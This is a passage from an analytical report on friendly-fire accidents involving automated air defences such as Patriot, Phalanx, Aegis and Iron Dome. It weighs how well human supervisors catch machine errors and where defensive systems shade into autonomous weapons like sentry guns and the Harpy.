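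Both the machine and the officer made mistakes, but the officer's was decisive. A radar can easily pick the towing aircraft instead of the target, because the aircraft is larger and the two are close together. Waiting to fire until the aircraft is out of range makes that error harmless.

Navies knew about this danger long before Phalanx. The NavWeaps account includes a recollection of a 1967 exercise in which a gun director on the destroyer USS *Halsey Powell* began following the tow cable towards the aircraft. A shell burst about halfway along the cable and cut it. The operators had been warned that their radar might follow the cable. The aircrew were shaken, but there was no loss.

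### The *Gettysburg* fires at its own carrier's jets

Shortly before 2 a.m. local time on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were about to land on the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The two people in the first jet ejected before a missile hit it. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) reports no deaths or major injuries.

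Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts much of the sequence of events from the navy's 152-page investigation. The carrier group had bombed Houthi targets in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis responded with drones and missiles sooner than the Americans expected. Commanders reassigned some of the returning jets to defend the ships. People on the *Gettysburg* believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly" and were then mistaken for anti-ship cruise missiles.

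Most of the equipment that could have corrected this was unreliable. Link 16, the data network that shares the positions of ships and aircraft, had failed for about three hours that evening and worked poorly even when it was running. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's IFF had several intermittent faults, and the sailors on duty didn't know it wasn't working. The *Gettysburg* had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar on the group's early-warning aircraft also had problems.

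According to the published findings, the ship's captain decided to shoot, so a human was in the loop, but the findings do not identify which Aegis setting was active. The investigation found that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him, that he had a poor grasp of the situation, and that his team could not help him regain a clear one. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* adds that the crew relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

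The navy relieved the captain in January 2025, but investigators did not attribute the incident to one person's error. The cruiser was in charge of the group's air defence, yet it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had taken no part in planning that night's strikes. An officer who briefed reporters said that the IFF problem extended well beyond the *Gettysburg*. The navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

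Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio after the first launch, but the officer running the carrier group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Both missiles left the ship within about a minute, so a quick order might have come too late to prevent the second launch. But a crew can destroy its own missile in flight, and a quick warning would have given the *Gettysburg* a chance to do so. The ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

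### Iron Dome's mistakes

During the fighting around Gaza in May 2021, an Iron Dome battery shot down an Israeli Skylark, a small reconnaissance drone that soldiers launch by hand. According to The War Zone's *Israel Admits Iron Dome Battery Shot Down One Of Its Own Drones* (2021), the military confirmed the loss but gave no cause, so it is unclear whether an operator approved the interception. One model of Skylark weighs 7 kilograms, and drones of that size are unlikely to carry identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment.

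In the same conflict, a battery fired at an Israeli F-15. According to Israel Hayom's *Iron Dome missile almost hit Israeli F-15 during Gaza conflict*, the battery's crew noticed the mistake seconds before impact and sent the interceptor a self-destruct command. Fragments damaged the jet, but the aircrew learned of the incident only after landing.

In this case, a person clearly prevented a loss after the launch. Even if an officer has only three to five seconds to approve an interception, the interceptor's flight gives people several more seconds to notice an error and cancel it. The damage to the F-15 shows how narrow the margin was. The option to cancel in flight also barely hinders the defenders when the target is real and nobody cancels, whereas a delay before launch can make the interception fail.

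Israeli officials had claimed that Iron Dome could distinguish hostile aircraft from harmless ones, and used this to persuade a foreign aviation authority to let civilian flights continue during the conflict. The drone incident is weak evidence against that claim, since an airliner is far larger and carries a transponder. The battery's firing at the F-15 is stronger evidence, because the F-15 is also a large aircraft.

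The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Iron Dome's new nemesis* (2024) reproduces part of an Israeli newspaper report about another Skylark, which a Tamir interceptor destroyed by mistake near the Lebanese border. Senior officers said that such errors had destroyed several drones and killed many migrating cranes. One explained that "when there is doubt, we launch". That policy makes sense when a mistake means losing a $50,000 interceptor and a small drone, and hesitation could let an armed drone through, but it would be reckless wherever the unidentified object might have people on board.

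### The South African gun

On 12 October 2007 an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and wounded more than a dozen during a live-fire exercise at the army's Lohatlha training ground. The gun, a computer-assisted weapon with two 35-millimetre barrels, swung away from its intended target and fired towards the soldiers at neighbouring guns.

Early press reports described a robot cannon with a suspected computer fault. South Africa's military inquiry instead blamed a small broken pin in the mechanism that turns the gun. Accounts of the exercise suggest the crew was using manual control at the time. Others have suspected the software, maintenance or handling, so the cause remains in dispute.

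If the inquiry was right, no computer selected the soldiers as targets, so the accident is little evidence about automatic targeting. In that case, human approval of the target could not have prevented the accident, because the crew had ordered fire at something else. A barrier that kept the barrels within a safe arc might have prevented it. Phalanx has software and mechanical limits of this kind to keep it from shooting its own ship.

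### Three F-15s over Kuwait

In the largest recent loss, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026, local time, during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said all six crew members had ejected safely. The incident may not have involved an automatic defensive weapon.

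New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) described a general consensus that a Patriot had shot down the three US F-15Es, and connected the incident to the debate about automated weapons. But three sources told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was to blame. According to the Journal's report, as summarised in The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026), a single jet had fired three missiles. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) noted that Air & Space Forces Magazine's own sources gave a similar account.

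Air Data News' *F-15 fighter jet crashed over Kuwait under unclear circumstances* suggested that the visible damage was consistent with a missile arriving from behind. A pursuing fighter could have fired it, but a missile launched from the ground can also reach an aircraft from the rear. In September, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service counted all three F-15Es as friendly-fire losses.

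Neither government appears to have published the investigation's result. Based on the anonymous sources, the Kuwaiti fighter is the more likely explanation, in which case a pilot fired the missiles. Even if a Patriot was responsible, its operating mode and the crew's actions would be unknown, so the incident supports no conclusion about automation.

### What the cases have in common

The Tornado, White's Hornet and the *Gettysburg*'s targets were all on their way home. A returning aircraft can look like an attacker, partly because it descends towards a place that friendly forces defend, often after a long mission in which its equipment may have failed. The Defense Science Board therefore recommended safe return corridors. A corridor protects an aircraft even when its transponder isn't transmitting, as long as the crews on the ground or at sea know where the corridor is and the aircraft stays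 inside it.

Identification problems also recur in different forms. The Tornado's IFF gave no reply, the *Vincennes* crew attributed another aircraft's reply to the airliner, and the *Gettysburg*'s equipment failed without the sailors on duty knowing. In each case the person who approved the shot relied on the same faulty information as everyone else. Approval works best when that person can check with a separate source, such as the carrier expecting the aircraft.

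The table gives the most likely answer for each case. It cannot show how often human approval prevents mistaken shots, because investigators rarely examine cases in which an operator refused to fire. Hawley, for example, mentions reports of close calls with Patriot's automatic mode in 1991, but these are only anecdotes.

| Case | Main cause | Harm | Did a person approve the shot? | Could approval have prevented the loss? |
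|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stark*, 1987 | Crew did not recognise the attack; gun on standby | 37 killed | No shot | No; the ship needed to fire |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Crew misread correct data | 290 killed | Yes | Yes, if the captain had known the aircraft was climbing |
| *Iwo Jima*, 1989 | Phalanx fired again at a falling drone | 1 killed | Apparently not the second burst | Probably |
| *Missouri*, 1991 | Unexplained Phalanx malfunction | Ship hit by four rounds | Reportedly not | Probably |
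| *Yugiri*, 1996 | Radar followed the towing aircraft; officer fired too early | Aircraft lost, crew survived | Yes | Yes, if the officer had waited |
| Tornado, 2003 | Broad missile criteria and silent IFF | 2 killed | Yes | Yes, with a short delay or a better view of the airspace |
| F/A-18, 2003 | False missile track and an order that released automatic fire | 1 killed | Not knowingly, by Hawley's account | Only with information from another source |
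| South African gun, 2007 | Probably a broken part; disputed | 9 killed | Yes, but for a different target | No |
| Skylark, 2021 | Not published | Drone lost | Unknown | Unknown |
| Israeli F-15, 2021 | Battery mistook the jet for a target | Aircraft damaged | Unknown | Perhaps; the crew prevented the loss after launch |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Faulty identification equipment and the captain's decision | Aircraft lost, crew survived | Yes | Yes, if the ship had checked with the carrier |
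| Three F-15Es, 2026 | Not established; a Kuwaiti pilot may have fired | Three aircraft lost, crews survived | Unknown; yes if a pilot fired | Unknown |

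## Whether a supervising crew can catch the machine's mistakes

To stop a mistaken shot, the person supervising an automatic weapon has to notice the target, understand that the computer is wrong about it, decide to intervene and press the right control. The system must then stop in time. If each of these five steps succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, the override works 59 per cent of the time.

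### Five steps against the clock

Suppose an operator who is already watching the screen takes 2 seconds to notice a new track, 10 to check its height, speed and IFF reply, 3 to decide and 1 to press the control. The system then takes 1 second to stop, for a total of 17 seconds. Asking another unit by radio whether the object is friendly adds 20, bringing the total to 37. The table compares these assumed times with the time available in engagements from earlier sections.

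| Engagement | Time before the shot | Enough to check the screen (17 s)? | Enough to ask by radio too (37 s)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goalkeeper, missile at twice the speed of sound | under 4 s | No | No |
| Phalanx, missile at 850 m/s | 17 s | Only just | No |
| Patriot, ballistic missile | 25 s | Yes | No |
| Phalanx, missile at 300 m/s | 49 s | Yes | Yes |
| Patriot, aircraft 80 km away | 260 s | Yes | Yes |

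A Goalkeeper operator who skips the check could still press the stop button within four seconds, but would have no reason to stop that shot rather than any other. An operator who stops one shot in ten at random will prevent a tenth of the mistakes, but will also keep the gun from firing at a tenth of the real missiles.

If time runs out, a weapon with a human in the loop doesn't fire, while one with a human on the loop does. Not firing saves a friendly aircraft but may let a missile through.

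A guided interceptor gives the crew extra time to catch a mistake because they can destroy the interceptor in flight, whereas a Phalanx crew can't recall its bullets. In the ballistic missile example, 15 seconds of flight would extend the crew's 25 seconds to 40, barely enough for the radio check.

The time available can be uncertain even for a real accident. The British inquiry into the 2003 Tornado shootdown put the Patriot crew's time at about a minute, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may be measured from different starting points. A crew with good communications could have asked about the aircraft within a minute, but could not have finished checking the screen in 10 seconds.

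### Long watches and rare errors

After the Patriot accidents, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, Texas, asked how to keep crews vigilant. In an email that Hawley quotes, he described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth measured this problem in the 1940s, after concern that radar operators were missing submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about a sixth of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

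An air defence crew may never see a false missile track in a whole tour of duty, which makes its task harder than Mackworth's test, where the double jumps came every two or three minutes on average. A new track is easier to notice than a double jump because it usually comes with a symbol or an alarm, but the operator still has the difficulty of recognising when the symbol is wrong.

Boredom alone is therefore a poor explanation for the best-known accidents. The crews that shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the Tornado in 2003 and an American F/A-18 in 2024 had all noticed the aircraft, and all expected an attack. They failed at the second step, understanding what they were looking at. Hawley thinks long monitoring harms this understanding too, because operators who have had little to do lose their picture of the airspace and have to rebuild it in a hurry when something goes wrong.

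A more accurate machine can make a crew worse at catching its mistakes, because operators who have only seen it be right have had no practice in spotting its errors. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

### Experiments on trusting the computer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Psychologists also study the opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

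The recent experiment closest to air defence took place at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets to sort pictures of aircraft into friendly and enemy by wing and tail shape, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most answers, the cadets received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some of the advice was wrong. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

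In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and members of the public 9 per cent. Those figures include rounds in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, according to the study's statistical model.

The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. The public got 52 per cent, hardly better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. A difference between the groups remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, but the model can't show that military training caused it.

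Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that people were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad. This finding looks unreliable. The researchers say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But the 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine test conditions included AI advice, which would give about 524 easier rounds with advice in total. They counted 516, so they seem to have included nearly all of them. Many of the "rejections" were probably cadets keeping a correct answer that the AI had just confirmed.

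The low rate at which cadets followed wrong advice is a more solid finding, but it may not apply to Patriot crews. The cadets decided before they saw the advice, whereas a Patriot operator sees the computer's label first. The cadets were also more willing to change an answer when the researchers described the adviser as well tested. That is sensible, but it would not have helped in 2003, when the army was telling its crews to trust the system.

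A larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), tested people with military experience. Shereshevsky (2026), who carried it out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes it in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. According to its abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments with a replica of a real AI targeting aid. They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

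This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to a computer. But the study compares trust in two sources, and a person can trust a computer less than an officer and still accept too many of its mistakes. The participants were also judging planned strikes, where refusing causes little delay and puts nobody on their own side in immediate danger. A Patriot crew that refuses to fire at an apparent missile may be hit by it.

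Whether an experiment finds automation bias also seems to depend on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Several of the nine studies gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The effect was weaker or absent when experts did work that resembled their real jobs. Expertise therefore seems to protect against automation bias, but Hawley found that Patriot crews lacked that expertise.

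### What Hawley found in Patriot crews

In 2004 Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory read the official inquiry reports, interviewed specialists and watched crews train. They traced the accidents to decisions made long before the war. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot's computer sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully correct this, and operators were not warned about it in training. Everyone assumed that the operators would make up for the computer's weakness, but nobody tested whether they could.

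The army's own board of inquiry was just as critical of the training, saying that Patriot was too lethal for crews with so little preparation and that they had practised "rote drills" instead of judgement. A crew could pass its evaluation by carrying out routines in the right order, without having to question a track.

Explanations written after an accident often make it look more predictable than it was. Hawley's is less open to this doubt than most, because he had described the dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992. A technical specialist on the army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. But Hawley admits that his field is much better at predicting what kinds of errors people will make than how many they will make or when.

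A later test, in 2006, supports his diagnosis. The army tried out new Patriot software and a larger command post that might take over firing decisions from the two operators in the van. The crews had completed their training without reaching the required standard. By Hawley's account, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were again far too frequent. In 2017 he reported that similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events didn't follow the script.

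By then he had become more pessimistic. He wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, and that officials would call a weapon supervised when it had little more than "a warm body" at the controls. He doubted whether anyone could say what training would be adequate, and thought it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

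Hawley thinks that a mass missile attack requires automation, and he doesn't conclude that it should be removed. He also warns that a crew can trust the computer too little and interfere when the computer needs to act quickly. His evidence is strongest on why Patriot crews failed to question the computer. It comes from one weapon and a few accidents, so it can't establish an error rate for supervisors in general.

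### Training for surprises

The training that Hawley recommends aims mainly at the second step of an override. Under time pressure, experts usually recognise a pattern, remember what tends to follow from it and notice when something doesn't fit, rather than compare a list of options. In the example above, an expert who needs 4 seconds instead of 10 to understand the track, and 1 instead of 3 to decide, would finish in 9 seconds instead of 17. That is just inside the 10 seconds Hawley gives for the Tornado, but no amount of practice would bring it within Goalkeeper's 4 seconds.

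*Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) divides the training into two stages. Crews first learn to handle ordinary engagements reliably. Specialists told the researchers that the army's entry-level certificate covered only this stage and amounted to a learner's permit. In the second stage, crews face ambiguous situations and surprises, such as a false track or a friendly aircraft that behaves oddly.

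Repeating the 2003 accidents in a simulator would not be enough, because the next fault will probably be different. Trainees also start to recognise a scenario after about three uses and try to beat it, so instructors need new ones regularly. Instructors should have done the job recently, and should tell crews exactly what they got wrong and let them try again.

Hawley and Mares estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or more than two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert. The number comes from psychologist Donald Norman's rule of thumb for complex skills, not from measurements of missile crews. Even as a rough guide, it conflicts with the army's habit of moving soldiers to new posts before they become proficient.

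The army has acted on some of this advice. It now teaches crews to question the computer's classifications, and *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop trainer that researchers have built for less experienced crew members. But Hawley found in 2017 that courses had not become much longer. Nobody has published a comparison of the mistakes made by Patriot crews trained in different ways, so the case for his programme relies on research into expertise in other fields and on the failures of the old training.

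### Has human control become meaningless?

Bode and Watts looked beyond Patriot, cataloguing the automated functions of 28 air defence systems and studying four sets of failures: the shootdowns of the Iranian, Malaysian and Ukrainian airliners, and the Patriot accidents of 2003. They argue that as militaries handed more tasks to computers, operators went from controlling these weapons to supervising them. In their view, the remaining role was small but "impossibly complex", because operators had little to do until they had to judge, within seconds, a computer's decision they had not been following.

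They call the resulting control meaningless in two senses. In some engagements the operator can't deliberate at all, because the system is too fast or too complicated. Over the decades, each new automated function has also left people with slightly less to decide. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, gives the example of the French Crotale missile system, which automates detection and tracking and leaves the operator a limited time to override its choice of sensor.

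Their third claim is that, by buying and using these weapons for decades, states have come to see a reduced human role as normal and appropriate without ever openly debating it. This could weaken any future treaty, because governments might define "meaningful human control" as whatever their air defence crews already do.

Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control over a particular shot:

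1. The operator understands how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses.
2. The operator understands the situation around the target.
3. The operator is able to question the system's choice instead of simply trusting it.

The conditions fit the accidents well. The officer whose order released the missile at the American F-18 apparently did not realise that the batteries would fire automatically, so he did not meet the first condition. The *Gettysburg*'s captain had lost track of his own carrier's aircraft and did not meet the second. The crew that shot down the Tornado met none of the three, because they had a poor view of the airspace, did not know how broad the computer's criteria were, and had learned not to doubt them.

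Human control is therefore meaningless in some decisions, clearly so for active protection on tanks and for ship guns against the fastest missiles. But crews of some automated air defences do have time to catch a mistake. An Iron Dome crew recognised an Israeli F-15 in time to destroy the interceptor.

The claim about passive supervision has weaker support. Crews chose to fire at all three airliners and at the Tornado, and only the F-18 was lost to a weapon in automatic mode. Bode and Watts could answer that someone who approves a shot relying on the computer's assessment is hardly in active control, but that describes the Tornado much better than the Iranian airliner, where the ship's data were correct and the crew misread them. Bode and Watts also chose their cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases can't show how often supervision succeeds.

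The catalogue doesn't fill this gap, because it mostly records what the machines can do. Watts acknowledged to a British parliamentary inquiry in 2023, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, that open sources generally can't verify the operator's part in authorising a strike. He also wrote that operators "on certain occasions appeared" to have lost their understanding of the situation. This claim is more careful than the one in the 2021 report and fits the evidence better.

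The evidence on norms is mixed. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accepted Iron Dome and Phalanx as being under meaningful human control, which suggests that even critics of autonomous weapons have come to see such arrangements as normal. But after the 2003 accidents, the US Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire, and the Defense Science Board recommended more human control. Bode and Watts regard such changes as tactical adjustments that did not alter the trend towards automation. They may be right, but militaries have not simply accepted whatever role automation leaves for people.

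### Limits set beforehand and the cost of delay

One reply to Bode and Watts is that people can exercise control before the engagement. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, gives the example of Aegis, which carries out the captain's intentions by following the captain's rules, without a separate decision for each missile. Davidovic sees no moral difference between choosing one target and defining a class of targets on equally good information. On this view, the better method is the one that leads to fewer mistakes.

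Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests that a commander could sign an "advance control directive" for a weapon that acts too fast for anyone to follow. This would resemble an advance care directive, in which patients say how doctors should treat them if they can no longer decide. Before signing, the commander would watch the weapon's decisions in a slowed-down simulation and work through them with experts.

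This answer is convincing for the fastest weapons, because no other kind of human judgement is possible there. But Devitt proposes the method without testing it. A slow simulation covers only the situations someone thought to include, and the earlier example of a fighter with a broken transponder shows how serious an omission can be. "Equally good information" is also hard to guarantee, because a commander who writes a rule months ahead can't know that a particular jet is due home in ten minutes. When there is time to question a target, Bode and Watts are right that limits set in advance don't replace a person who can do so.

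Human supervision may also make the results worse. Suppose a supervisor prevents half of all mistaken shots, but the delay lets through 2 per cent of the missiles that the battery would otherwise have stopped. In 2003, Patriot faced nine missiles and fired at two friendly aircraft. In a campaign like that, the supervisor would save one aircraft on average and let a missile through about once in every five or six campaigns. In an attack with 100 missiles and one misidentified aircraft, the same supervisor would have an even chance of saving the aircraft and would let two missiles through on average.

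So whether to require human approval depends on the expected mix of targets. This supports the Aegis practice of keeping separate rules for attacks that could overwhelm the crew, but it doesn't support leaving automatic fire on for weeks in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

Critics also reply that human judgement causes accidents. The accidents involving the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg* prove that it can, but they don't prove that the machine would have done better. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The navy's investigation supports only the narrower claim that the system correctly recorded the aircraft's climb and civilian code.

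Davidovic agrees with Bode and Watts that oversight can be an illusion, and adds a reason from testing. When operators reject a correct recommendation in trials, developers change the display or the training until the operators accept it. Suppose operators keep refusing to fire at a real target because an object beside it looks like a school bus. Removing that object from the screen would improve the trial results, but it would also remove information the operators need when the object really is a school bus.

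Tests that score a crew on how often it agrees with the computer will therefore give higher marks as the crew becomes less useful as a check. A fairer test would add false tracks to an exercise without warning the crew, then count how many of them the crew rejects and how many real missiles it wrongly refuses to engage. No such figures appear to be public for Phalanx, Patriot or Iron Dome.

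## Where defensive systems become lethal autonomous weapons

Supervisors will miss some of a machine's mistakes, so the case for automatic defence depends heavily on limiting what a mistake can hit. A gun built to shoot only at missiles near its own ship usually does little harm when it fires at the wrong object. Similar software is far more dangerous if it is used to target people, or to search a wide area for hours with nobody able to stop it.

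In *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Kayser and Pletsch (2023) define autonomous weapons broadly, as any weapon that detects a target and applies force to it based on what its sensors pick up, without a person choosing that target. They count Phalanx in automatic mode as an early example, but add that such guns have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than newer weapons because of where the guns are and what they shoot at.

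### Five limits on automatic fire

People who find these weapons acceptable usually point to some combination of five limits:

1. The targets are missiles, rockets and shells. If the weapon fires at a shell that would have landed in a field, it wastes ammunition but kills nobody.
2. The weapon stays with the ship, base or vehicle it protects, so it endangers only what comes close.
3. It covers a small area for a short time, which gives the commander's forecast of what will turn up there less chance to go wrong.
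4. The surroundings are simple. Very few harmless objects fly just above the sea at 300 metres per second.
5. A crew is present. Its members can notice that a friendly helicopter is returning and switch the weapon off.

Real weapons meet these limits only roughly. Kayser and Pletsch describe the older guns as static, which is wrong for a gun on a warship. A destroyer travelling at 30 knots covers more than 1,300 kilometres in a day and may go from open ocean to the approaches of a busy airport. But its crew travels with the gun and can see that the surroundings have changed.

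Weapons called defensive also vary greatly in the area they cover. Phalanx has an effective range of 1,490 metres, so it covers about 7 square kilometres. The Russian S-400 air defence system has a reported range of 250 kilometres, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen, so it could cover about 196,000 square kilometres, more than twice the area of Austria.

### Targets with people aboard

Ship guns such as Phalanx can also fire at fast attack boats, and the camera on Phalanx Block 1B helps its crew engage helicopters. These targets carry people, and the gun's simple rules work much less well against them. A fast attack boat can travel at 45 knots (23 metres per second). Coastguard launches, smugglers' speedboats and some ferries travel at similar speeds, and any of them may head towards a warship for an innocent reason.

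The argument that an operator has no time to decide also mostly doesn't apply to boats. A boat 3.7 kilometres away needs about 160 seconds to reach the ship at that speed, compared with 12 seconds for a missile at 300 metres per second. The operator therefore has time to look at the boat through the camera and decide whether to fire, unless several boats attack at once or the boat carries missiles.

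The same change occurs within a single system, Patriot. It uses the same launcher and computer against missiles and aircraft, but only aircraft have pilots, and the US Army told its first crews not to use automatic mode against aircraft. Boulanin and Verbruggen report a similar restriction on Aegis, whose fully automatic mode is reserved for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles, although Aegis can also take part in attacks. That restriction comes from how the navy uses Aegis, since the computer will apply whatever conditions the captain approves.

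### Guns that watch for people

A robotic sentry gun is a turret that detects and follows people who enter an area. Boulanin and Verbruggen found only three models: South Korea's SGR-A1 (2006) and Super aEgis II (2010), and Israel's Sentry Tech (2007). All three are stationary and cover a limited area, so they meet most of the five limits, but they fail the most important one because they target people.

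The guns use ordinary and infrared cameras and detect people mainly by heat and movement. The Super aEgis II can reportedly detect a person 3 kilometres away by day and 2.2 kilometres away at night, but it cannot distinguish a soldier from a civilian. The SGR-A1 could reportedly recognise raised arms as surrender, and the Super aEgis II can reportedly sense explosives under outer clothing. Its maker, the South Korean firm DODAAM, was also developing software to identify friends and enemies by their uniforms. None of these features would protect a wounded soldier who cannot raise his arms or a farmer who wears no uniform.

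The Sentry Tech guns guarded Israel's border with Gaza. When one detected somebody, it alerted an operator, who took control and could warn the person over a loudspeaker before deciding whether to fire. The SGR-A1 reportedly worked the same way and needed at least two people, an operator and a commander, so both systems had a human in the loop. Contrary to press reports, South Korea never placed the SGR-A1 in the Demilitarized Zone on its border with North Korea, because the 1953 armistice bans weapons there. The South Korean army tried the gun in Afghanistan and Iraq and later retired it.

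DODAAM originally designed the Super aEgis II to do everything by itself, including questioning and warning people through a speech system. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards. The company then gave it three modes, with a human in, on or out of the loop. In the first, an operator enters a password to unlock the gun and then gives the order to fire.

According to DODAAM, all its customers had chosen the first mode by the 2017 survey. The known users were Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which used the weapon to guard air bases and other important sites. This is encouraging evidence that armed forces themselves resist automatic fire at people, but it rests on the manufacturer's word, and customers could still switch to the unsupervised mode.

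Sentry guns also have little need for automatic fire. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second takes more than half an hour to cover 3 kilometres. A gunman could start shooting well before reaching the turret, but an operator would still normally have minutes to decide. The main advantage of automation is that it can keep watch without lapses, and an alarm that alerts an operator provides most of that benefit without letting the gun fire on its own.

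Kayser and Pletsch want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because they think killing someone for matching a simplified profile violates human dignity. Artillery crews also kill people they have never seen, which is a difficulty for this argument. But they at least act on someone's decision that a particular place is a target at that moment, while an unsupervised sentry gun may fire at a person who arrives weeks after the last human decision.

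Their legal argument is stronger. Whether a person is a lawful target can change within seconds, for example when a soldier surrenders, but a missile in flight cannot surrender. Others reply that an unsupervised gun could be lawful in a sealed zone where no civilians could reasonably be expected. Boulanin and Verbruggen record both positions. The second depends on the zone staying empty, but someone may cross even a closed border zone to defect.

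### A weapon that goes looking for radars

Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition that finds and attacks radars. Its makers developed it after the 1982 Lebanon war, in which Israel used decoy drones and radar-homing missiles with great success against air defences. Before launch, people choose its route and the area where it may attack. Once there, the Harpy searches for radar signals, selects a target by preset rules and dives into it, and it has no mode in which a person approves the attack.

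The Harpy's rule for recognising a target is about as simple as those of Phalanx. A radar has to transmit to work, and few other objects give off such a signal. The danger comes from how large an area the Harpy can cover and how long it can fly. A newer version, the Harpy NG, can stay in the air for nine hours. At an assumed speed of 50 metres per second, it would fly about 1,600 kilometres in that time.

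A ship gun may also stay in automatic mode for hours, but its crew can keep checking what is nearby. The last human judgement about the Harpy's target area may be made before launch. If a commander approves an area at six in the morning and the enemy parks a mobile radar next to a hospital there at noon, the Harpy would still attack the radar, because its signal is the same wherever it is parked. Most radars also have people working beside them, so attacks on radars kill people too.

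A conventional anti-radar missile works in much the same way at the end of its flight, but the crew has normally detected a particular radar before firing it. An army can launch a Harpy without knowing whether any radar is in the area.

The Harpy NG and the related Harop also have a mode with a human in the loop. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that users seemed to prefer this mode for targets such as armoured vehicles and to reserve full autonomy for radars. Azerbaijan reportedly used it when its Harops hit six Armenian targets in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016. One was a bus full of volunteers, so human approval did not prevent the weapon's use against people.

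Britain, Germany and the United States all began developing loitering weapons that could attack by themselves, then abandoned the work. Cost and technical problems were partly responsible, but Boulanin and Verbruggen cite controversy over autonomous targeting as a key reason. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times, although the US Navy had by then relied on Phalanx for years.

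Boulanin and Verbruggen's survey includes two types of offensive weapon that find and attack targets by themselves, loitering weapons and the British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile, although they call loitering weapons the only known type. The Brimstone searches an assigned area for armoured vehicles and reportedly rejects buses, cars and buildings.

### From the grenade to the person who fired it

Trophy can also calculate where a grenade or missile was fired from by extending its track backwards. An error of half a degree in the direction would misplace the launch point by about 3 metres for a grenade fired from 300 metres away, which in a street can be the distance from one window to the next. For a missile fired from 2 kilometres away, the launch point would be off by about 17 metres.

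The crew now receives the launch location and decides what to do with it, as one crew did near Gaza in 2011. An engineer could instead send the location to a machine gun on the turret that fires automatically. The calculation, harmless when it only appears on a screen, would then select a person as a target, though many people would still call this defence because it answers an attack. The person who fired may have run 40 metres in the ten seconds since, and somebody else may be at the launch point.

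### Ukraine's automatic guns and interceptor drones

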